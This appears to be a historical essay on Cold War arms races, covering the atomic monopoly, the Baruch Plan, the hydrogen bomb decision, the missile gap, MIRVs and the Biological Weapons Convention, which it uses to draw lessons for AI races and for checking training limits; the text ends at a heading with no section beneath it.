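The United States had very few bombs for most of the monopoly. The table gives the official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and the higher estimates from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Official figure | NRDC estimate |
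|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Secretary of State James Byrnes had wanted to take a hard line with Moscow, but by December 1945 he saw that the bomb was not helping in negotiations, and he agreed to propose international control. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to the western half of Berlin. The United States sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American atomic bombs may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, though neither side wanted another war anyway.

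Some Americans considered using the monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb by force. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy a potential enemy's atomic plants before they became a threat. Truman never adopted this idea. In April 1950 NSC 68, a strategy paper written for him, rejected preventive war as morally repugnant. It also argued that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and warned that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. There was some reason to doubt that bombing would force a surrender. By Ord's figures, conventional bombing had killed about 500,000 Soviet civilians in the Second World War, and the country had fought on.

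So four years as the only nuclear power did not give the United States a decisive advantage. This counts against the hope that a six-month lead in AI would bring dominance. Someone who expects superintelligence to find and disable a rival's weapons could reply that the bomb could not do that, and that the United States never seriously tried to exploit its monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote the State Department a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The group proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, because they did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would be far ahead.

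Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted violators to be punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and no country to be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union would first have to open its territory to a survey of its atomic resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, and could back out before then without losing much.

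Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto, would share scientific information and see that countries obeyed. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

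Each country's plan required the other to give up its main protection first, meaning bombs for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Baruch's demand for an early survey suited American interests, but it also met a real need, because a ban without inspectors would have depended on trust. The mistakes over Bitterfeld show that American intelligence could not measure Soviet uranium production from outside. It could detect a test, which surprised the Soviets, according to History News Network, but only after the bomb had been built.

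Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better sequence would have saved the talks. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost what hope it had in them, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. An earlier offer might have had a better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on controlling it. Churchill refused. Ord points out that the two leaders had little to lose, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, but he is unsure whether Bohr's proposal would have prevented an arms race.

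### Limits of the comparison

Verification was probably easier for the bomb than it would be for AI. Making a bomb takes uranium and very large plants, which governments could have controlled with little disruption to other industries, whereas the chips that train AI models have thousands of ordinary uses. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments ran all the early nuclear work, while private companies lead in AI and would probably keep developing it whatever governments did. In 1946, two governments could have stopped nearly all the nuclear work if they had agreed.

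The dangers also look different. By 1946 everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and governments still failed to agree on controlling the bomb. Losing control of an AI is harder to picture, and governments may have to act on that risk before anything comparable has happened. On the other hand, the worst danger from the bomb was that an enemy would use it, so Washington and Moscow had less of a common interest in restraint than Washington and Beijing now have in preventing loss of control.

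A nuclear lead also loses most of its value once the other side can retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful. An atomic bomb also cannot design a better one, so the American lead in 1945 could not help extend itself as a lead in AI might.

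## The hydrogen bomb: build it or propose a test ban

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the United States faced a choice much like the present one over AI. It could try to restore its lead by building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that might not work. Or it could offer not to test one as long as the Soviet Union held back too, and watch for violations from outside Soviet territory. President Truman, whose advisers never presented the second option to him, ordered the bomb in January 1950.

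### A weapon that needed a test

A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to fuse atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is the weight an aircraft or ship can carry. The General Advisory Committee (1949), nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), expected the Super to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs.

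Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee saw a better than even chance of success within five years, but it warned that calculations could not show whether a design would work. That would take at least one full-scale explosion, and possibly many. The need for testing made the engineers' work harder, but it also created an opportunity for arms control, because no government could rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested.

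### Two ways to hold back

The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, with one member away in Europe. None of the eight present would endorse an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In the same report, however, they recommended more atomic bombs for battlefield use and supported work on boosting, which adds a little fusion fuel to an atomic bomb to make it more efficient.

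Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. If the Soviets built one anyway, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but it took the Soviets only about six years.

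The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, objected just as strongly on moral grounds but tied American restraint to that of other countries. They wanted Truman to invite all nations to pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They thought that even without inspectors, another power's test could very probably "be detected by available physical means". They had recent evidence from 3 September, when an American aircraft east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected the radioactive air that revealed the Soviet atomic test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", as quoted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

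The majority's proposal relied on the Soviets following the American example, while Fermi and Rabi's relied on being able to catch them if they didn't.

### Why Truman went ahead

Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, had called on 5 October for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller had promoted the weapon for years, and had told Fermi in 1945 that if it was possible, nobody could do more than delay it. Two other prominent physicists and Senator Brien McMahon joined the campaign. Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, sums up their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). They argued that Soviet success was only a matter of time, so renouncing the bomb would make the United States a second-class power at best, and that building it was morally no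 different from building any other weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added that a Soviet monopoly "would be intolerable", and American accelerationists now say almost the same about China.

The AEC split three to two against the programme. Truman handed the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed it. Acheson could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example, and Oppenheimer and Conant never gave him a solid reason. On 31 January 1950 the three men took their recommendation to Truman in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

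McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to two presidents, examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right to choose an all-out programme over unilateral restraint, the two options on offer. But the United States could also have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have let both countries continue theoretical work and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and they did not lobby for it. Secrecy kept it from anyone outside the government who might have developed or promoted it, and Truman was hurrying to decide before a public debate began.

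American policy on inspections was also an obstacle. That autumn, Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for international control, which grew out of the Baruch Plan, would face too much opposition within the government to be approved in time. So the demand for thorough inspections, reasonable in itself, helped rule out a narrower agreement that could have worked without them.

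### The attempt to postpone the first test

Some of the opponents tried again in 1952, as the first full test approached. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, reports that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, had called the weapon "morally wrong and unwise for our National security" two weeks after Truman's announcement and later opposed the test. Vannevar Bush, who served with Oppenheimer on a panel advising Acheson on disarmament, made the most determined effort.

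At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. Americans could detect a violation without inspecting Soviet territory. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he offered this only as an illustration. An official named Ferguson objected that it would undercut the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament.

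In June the panel heard two experts who disagreed about the Soviets. Bundy (1952), then the panel's secretary, enclosed the minutes in his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* but did not name the witnesses. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay, since the Soviets would keep working towards a hydrogen bomb anyway. A scientist replied that American success would strongly encourage them, and that they might not go ahead without it.

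By September the panel favoured postponing the test. It argued that a successful test would show the Soviets the bomb was possible, and that they might learn how it worked from the fallout. It also thought the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make waiting safe. Paul Nitze, Acheson's head of policy planning, answered that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb would frighten them into disarmament. Acheson and the new defense secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and it never reached Truman.

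### How long the lead lasted

The dates and designs below come from York and from Wellerstein's *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (2012). A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Test | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American, Mike | 10 megatons | A small atomic explosion ignites a large mass of liquid deuterium; over 50 tons, too heavy to be a weapon |
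| November 1952 | American, King | 500 kilotons | A very large atomic bomb without fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet, Joe-4 | 400 kilotons | A large amount of atomic explosive ignites a little solid fusion fuel; a bomber could carry it |
| 1 March 1954 | American, Bravo | 15 megatons | Like Mike, but with solid fuel and easily adapted for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet, RDS-37 | A few megatons | Similar in principle to Bravo; dropped from an aircraft |

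Mike used an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in March 1951, which allows a small atomic bomb to set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. Joe-4 used a different design that could not have reached the megaton range.

The United States was first by three years if only the Teller–Ulam type counts as a hydrogen bomb. Its lead in versions that an aircraft could carry was about 20 months, from Bravo to RDS-37. But Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* lists the August 1953 test, Joe-4, as the first Russian H-bomb and Bravo as the first American one that could be dropped. By that count, the Soviet Union had a usable weapon more than six months earlier. This was less alarming than it sounds, because the United States had tested King, a more powerful bomb with no fusion fuel, nine months before Joe-4.

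The lead did not bring about the disarmament Nitze had hoped for, nor did it make Washington more willing to stop testing. In June 1954, less than four months after Bravo, the National Security Council decided that the United States should not agree to a test moratorium for the time being. Anthropic expects AI safety talks to go best when America is far ahead, but in 1954 the United States was ahead and did not want to give up its advantage.

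### If the United States had waited

Strauss later argued that if the Americans had begun only after a successful Soviet test, they might never have had time to catch up. York tested this claim in his 1975 article, whose argument became the core of his book *The Advisors*. He assumed that Truman renounced the Super in January 1950 and that the Soviets carried on anyway. The United States would still have improved its ordinary atomic bombs, as the General Advisory Committee wanted, so it would have had the King bomb by November 1952 or sooner.

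In both of York's cases, the Soviets test Joe-4 in August 1953, as they did in reality. The Americans see at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear and start a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, which took less than three years, they would have tested a device like Mike in April 1956. York thought they might have tested one by September 1955, because by 1953 they would have had much better computers, as well as results from boosted bombs.

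| | First American multi-megaton test | First Soviet multi-megaton test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In his most probable case, the Soviets test later because they would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed. In the worst case, they don't need that help, and the United States finishes between two months ahead and five months behind.

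York did not think that five months would have mattered, since it typically takes several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. By Wellerstein's figures, the United States also had 3,057 atomic bombs in 1955, while the Soviet Union had 200. It had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory as well. A delay of a few months was tolerable because the country's atomic bombs already deterred attack.

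The argument is weakest on the date of the American test. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme. They had it while completing calculations for George, a 1951 fusion experiment that was a response to the first Soviet atomic test. Without that work the idea might have come later, and the Soviets could have been a year or two ahead. York's "worst plausible" case would then be too optimistic about the United States. Even so, Wellerstein doubts that a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs would have changed the strategic situation much, given the American atomic arsenal.

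York was not a neutral judge. He argues in the preface to his book, which Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes, that American policies sped up the arms race more than national security required. But Bundy agrees with him on the technical point and calls Strauss's fear "almost surely nonsense". Bundy objects on political grounds that no president could have escaped severe damage after renouncing the bomb and then watching the Soviets apparently succeed. This objection counts heavily against the majority's plan but less against a mutual ban, because a president would have had a much better defence if Stalin had refused the ban or broken it.

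### Would Stalin have agreed?

American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. York dates the high-priority Soviet programme to late 1949 or early 1950, about the same time as the American one, and both countries had studied the hydrogen bomb for years before that. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin, and that the Soviet leadership would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

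Joe-4 also suggests that the Soviet programme had its own momentum, since it came only nine months after Mike and used a different design. How much the later Soviet bomb owed to Mike is still disputed. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue in a 1990 article, reposted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that Mike's fallout may have shown the Soviets the essential secret, which was to compress the fusion fuel strongly. The British did learn this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. But the Soviets later said they had bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout, and their equipment was probably not good enough for it.

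This evidence is much stronger against unilateral restraint than against offering a test ban. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have lost almost nothing, since it had no workable design to test before March 1951. It would have given up more if they had accepted, because the George experiment involved fusion and a ban might have covered it. The problem might also have passed to other leaders, since Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the Soviets had any fusion device to test. York thought a delay might have left the matter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously, though he put the chance of success at much less than even.

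### Checking a ban from a distance

Fermi and Rabi were right about detection. After two Soviet tests in 1951, the US Air Force saw no sign of the high-energy neutrons that would indicate a thermonuclear weapon, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*. So the Americans could detect a test and tell what kind of bomb had exploded. Later assessments combined fallout with seismic recordings and measurements of heat, sound and light, as Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* describes.

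Their pledge covered more than this method could check. Americans could not see from outside whether Soviet scientists were designing a bomb or building one without testing it, which is why Bundy's version banned only tests. Even a test ban would have needed a rule on boosted bombs, because they also involve fusion and the General Advisory Committee wanted to develop them. The method worked best for large explosions in the open air, and Bundy noted in 1982 that a ban on all tests, including small underground ones, would require on-site inspections.

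A violator would also have learned whether its bomb worked before anyone detected the test. This was tolerable because the violator would still have needed time to build an arsenal. American officials expected to need about 18 months after the Mike test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile, so the other side would have had time to respond while its atomic bombs still deterred an attack.

A ban that outsiders can check therefore has to forbid a step that a cheater cannot skip, that can be detected from abroad, and that comes well before the danger. The first hydrogen bomb test met all three conditions. Training a powerful AI model is also hard to skip, but it releases no debris that other countries could detect, and the model can be used the day training ends.

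## Long-range missiles: a false gap and a lost lead

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. They made the opposite mistake with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from 1957 to 1961, forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. A decade later the United States did have a lead, in missiles that carried several warheads each. It chose to exploit that lead rather than trade it for a ban, and the Soviet Union caught up in about five years.

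### Forecasts of hundreds

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the CIA (1957) expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By early 1959 the CIA (1959) thought they would have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961.

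These figures come from the National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services wrote together, recording their disagreements in footnotes. A declassified CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* by Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares some of these figures with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

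| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in mid-1961 | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

So the February 1960 forecast for the following summer was at least 35 times too high. The analysts knew the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

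Some analysts had doubts. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied guided missiles, reported in February 1960 that nobody had identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites. He estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the United States had missed the evidence because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. At the time, nobody could prove either side wrong.

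### Who gained from the high figures

The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs and bombers, gave the highest figures from 1960 on. Its generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces. Several influential senators supported them, including Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, who won the presidency in 1960. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the supposed gap influenced that very close election.

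The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. In June 1961 they correctly put the Soviet force at "a few" launchers. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, and Parkinson and Potter observe that these supported each service's short-term interests. So the Army and Navy may have been closer to the truth partly because a small Soviet force suited them.

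Lowering an estimate also caused political trouble. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators that the Soviet programme was orderly and not a crash effort. Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the "yardstick" for the threat had changed.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in June. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, reported in May 1961 that the programme was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev was bluffing.

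### What the satellites showed

On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph several suspected launch sites, but Soviet forces shot it down, and flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter believe the mission would have found launch facilities at two of the sites and cast doubt on the forecasts.

The replacement was Corona, a secret satellite programme that returned its film to Earth in capsules. The first successful camera mission, in August 1960, gave the United States its first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. A December mission photographed an ICBM site, and by the following summer the pictures were good enough to identify two launch complexes.

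By September 1961 analysts thought the photographs gave them good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out to be empty, so they cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 that summer.

The photographs also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so the analysts had been right about that threat.

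### Did the American build-up cause the Soviet one?

The United States kept building missiles long after the gap had disappeared. The mid-year figures below come from William Potter's *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (1977).

| Year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | American submarine missiles | Soviet submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 424 | 90 | 224 | 107 |
| 1965 | 854 | 224 | 496 | 107 |
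| 1967 | 1,054 | 570 | 656 | 107 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,028 | 656 | 196 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,513 | 656 | 448 |
| 1975 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 656 | 784 |

Most of the new missiles were Minutemen in underground silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. The scare helped justify them, but both programmes were already under way, so the scare does not explain the whole build-up.

Some people argue that these missiles provoked the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet high command saw from satellite pictures that American silos stood close together and had little protection, and concluded that the missiles were for striking first. The timing also fits this argument. In March 1963 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match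 American numbers, although the analysts did not expect the Soviets to accept inferiority, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). Six years later the two countries had almost the same number of ICBMs.

But Penkovsky had warned in spring 1961, before most of the American expansion, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The Soviet ICBM force also kept growing after the American one stopped at 1,054, and was larger by 1970. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet records of the 1970s programmes, concluded that their main cause was "the inertia of the military industrial complex" (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money, *The Soviet Missile Threat*, 2008). The American build-up probably made the Soviet build-up of the 1960s faster and larger, but it does not explain the later growth well.

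It is also unclear what the American lead achieved. President Nixon later said that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been "no contest" because the United States had a ten-to-one advantage. His adviser Henry Kissinger was less sure by 1974, when both countries had thousands of warheads. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*.

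### Several warheads on one missile

In the early 1960s American planners had more targets than Minuteman missiles. One solution was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a final stage, which releases them one after another toward different targets. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, supported the idea because many warheads could overwhelm a Soviet missile defense. MIRVs also gave him a reason to refuse the generals more missiles, according to *The Origin of MIRV*.

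MIRVs change the arithmetic of a first strike. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 62% chance of destroying a silo. *The Origin of MIRV* gives this figure for a small warhead accurate to about an eighth of a mile.

- With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 1,000 missiles destroys 620 of the other side's. It has none left, and its victim has 380.
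- With six warheads per missile, the attacker can fire 500 missiles and aim three warheads at each silo. A silo then has a 5.5% chance of surviving (0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38). The attacker still has 500 missiles, and its victim has about 55.

Each missile fired destroys 0.62 enemy missiles in the first case and 1.89 in the second. When this exchange ratio is above one, the attacker destroys more missiles than it fires. Both countries can calculate this, so each has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

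A real attack would go less well than the example. Some missiles would fail, one explosion could destroy the next warhead to arrive, and the victim might launch its missiles before they were hit. The example also leaves out submarines, which are very hard to find. William Potter argues that MIRVs on submarines made a first strike less attractive, because more warheads would survive for retaliation. So although MIRVs endangered the missiles in silos, they did not make a first strike safe. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said that even after a devastating attack the United States could kill more than 30% of the Soviet population.

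### Why a ban had to come early

Satellite photos showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA science official, told the Senate that several small warheads could replace a large one without changing the outside of the missile. To count them, an inspector would have to look inside the missile's nose or X-ray it from close by, which neither government was likely to allow.

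Flight tests were much easier to observe. Ships and aircraft near the impact area could watch the warheads come down, and radar and satellites could detect the launch. William Potter quotes this explanation from articles by Ted Greenwood, who also wrote *Making the MIRV* (1975), a study of how the Pentagon came to build the weapon.

A ban on testing could therefore be checked, but only while neither country had tested enough to trust the weapon. After that, each would have to assume that the other was deploying it. In October 1969 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) called that threshold the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either country had reached it. But little time was left, because the United States had first tested MIRVs in August 1968, had flown seven Minuteman tests by June 1969 and planned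 21 more in the following year.

Even a test ban was not foolproof. Some witnesses told the committee that the Soviets might test a missile with only one of its warheads, or release chaff to confuse American radar. The Soviets were also testing a simpler system that dropped several warheads on the same target, and American experts disagreed about whether it was a MIRV. Most witnesses thought a ban would have to cover both systems, and the committee also wanted rules for how each country tested its missiles.

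AI may have a similar point of no return. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which model its chips are running. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, it can copy and hide the weights, so limits on training would probably be easier to check than limits on models that already exist.

### An offer made to be refused

Gerard Smith, who led the American side in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed in 1969 that both countries freeze the number of missile launchers and ban both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him present the plan to the Soviets.

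Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the technical lead, but Congress was pressing for a ban. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) draws on declassified records to describe how they responded. In April 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deploying MIRVs, but not producing them, and insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union that Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment, but not testing, and to have no inspections. Each offer protected the country that made it, since the Americans had nearly finished their tests and the Soviets had not begun theirs.

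The United States deployed its first MIRVs on Minuteman missiles in 1970 and on submarines in 1971. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreement, which limited launchers, but not warheads, for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy calculated that the United States would still be ahead in warheads, by about 5,900 to 3,700. Kissinger told senators that this lead would last as long as the agreement was in force, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

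### The Soviet Union catches up

The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the Americans. Kieninger dates the first deployment of MIRVs on Soviet ICBMs to 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV* dates it to 1975. Soviet submarines did not have them until 1978, seven years after American submarines.

Soviet ICBMs were larger, so each could carry more or heavier warheads. The House committee had reported in 1969 that both supporters and opponents of MIRVs said the Soviet Union would end up with the advantage if the two countries put them on all their missiles. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. A Defense Department history records the fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

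By then the United States had little to offer in exchange for limits. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed a freeze on tests of land-based MIRVs, which would have let the Americans keep theirs and stopped the Soviets from developing any. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, refused. Kissinger said privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

The fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos may have been another false alarm. Podvig's summary of his research, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008), concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. If he is right, the United States lost its lead without ever facing the first-strike threat it feared. American planners still had to act on what they believed at the time.

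### Kissinger's regret and the case for the decision

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he should have considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully when the decision was made. Five years later he told senators that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Michael Krepon doubts the 1974 explanation in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). He points to a July 1970 memo, written just as the United States was starting to deploy MIRVs, in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos.

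The case for going ahead with MIRVs was serious. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year while the American total stayed the same, and Kissinger saw MIRVs as the way to offset this. The Soviets had also begun to build a missile defence around Moscow, and the Pentagon doubted that it could tell whether they were expanding it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Moscow might also have refused a ban, as it had refused a freeze the United States proposed in 1964, when the Soviets were far behind.

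These are good reasons not to stop alone, but they do not explain why Nixon would not let Smith ask. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have lost very little, since it could have carried on testing. Smith's plan also dealt with the growth in Soviet missiles, because it would have frozen launchers in 1969, when the two countries had almost equal numbers of ICBMs. By 1972 the Soviets had about 500 more than the United States.

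### Limits after deployment

The two countries could still limit MIRVs after 1970, but only loosely. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each country could put them on up to 1,320 missiles. Under the American counting rule, once either country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted towards the limit, whatever it carried, so nobody had to look inside the missiles to count them. But the limit was so high that the Soviets could not have come close to it before about 1981, even with a crash programme.

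William Potter suggested banning flight tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs. The Air Force planned to fire about seven such Minutemen a year to make sure they still worked. Without tests, commanders would gradually lose confidence in the missiles' accuracy, which matters much more for hitting a silo than for hitting a city. Other countries could verify the ban from a distance, even after the missiles were deployed. Potter admitted that nobody could say how quickly confidence would fade, and both countries would still have the warheads in the meantime.

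## Two arms treaties, without and with inspections

Satellites could count missile silos, but they could not detect biological weapons being grown in a laboratory or track missiles moved by truck at night. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on both biological weapons and mobile missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles put inspectors at factory gates, and both countries destroyed the missiles they had declared.

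### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme because his government thought the weapons had little military use. The Biological Weapons Convention later extended the ban to every country that joined. It relied on governments to watch one another. A government that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) notes that whether a country breaks the ban by keeping germs also depends on its intent, because the convention allows germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

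Between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that reported to the defence ministry. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or hardier.

Russia still keeps the records secret, so estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on defectors. Ken Alibek, once a deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000, including some 40,000 in Biopreparat, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a total of 25,000 to 32,000. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik became the first scientist to defect from Biopreparat. He described a programme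 ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, the Federation of American Scientists reports.

Zilinskas traces the expansion partly to scientists who wanted money for genetic engineering and knew the army would pay for it. They argued that the Americans were doing the same. Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme later attended KGB briefings which claimed that the American work continued, and many people in the programme never learned that the United States had given up its weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that it had.

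The Soviet Union got little visible benefit from its secret lead in biological weapons. The lead might have mattered in a war, but secret weapons cannot deter anyone. The United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so it lost little by ending its biological weapons program alone.

### Sixty-six deaths in Sverdlovsk

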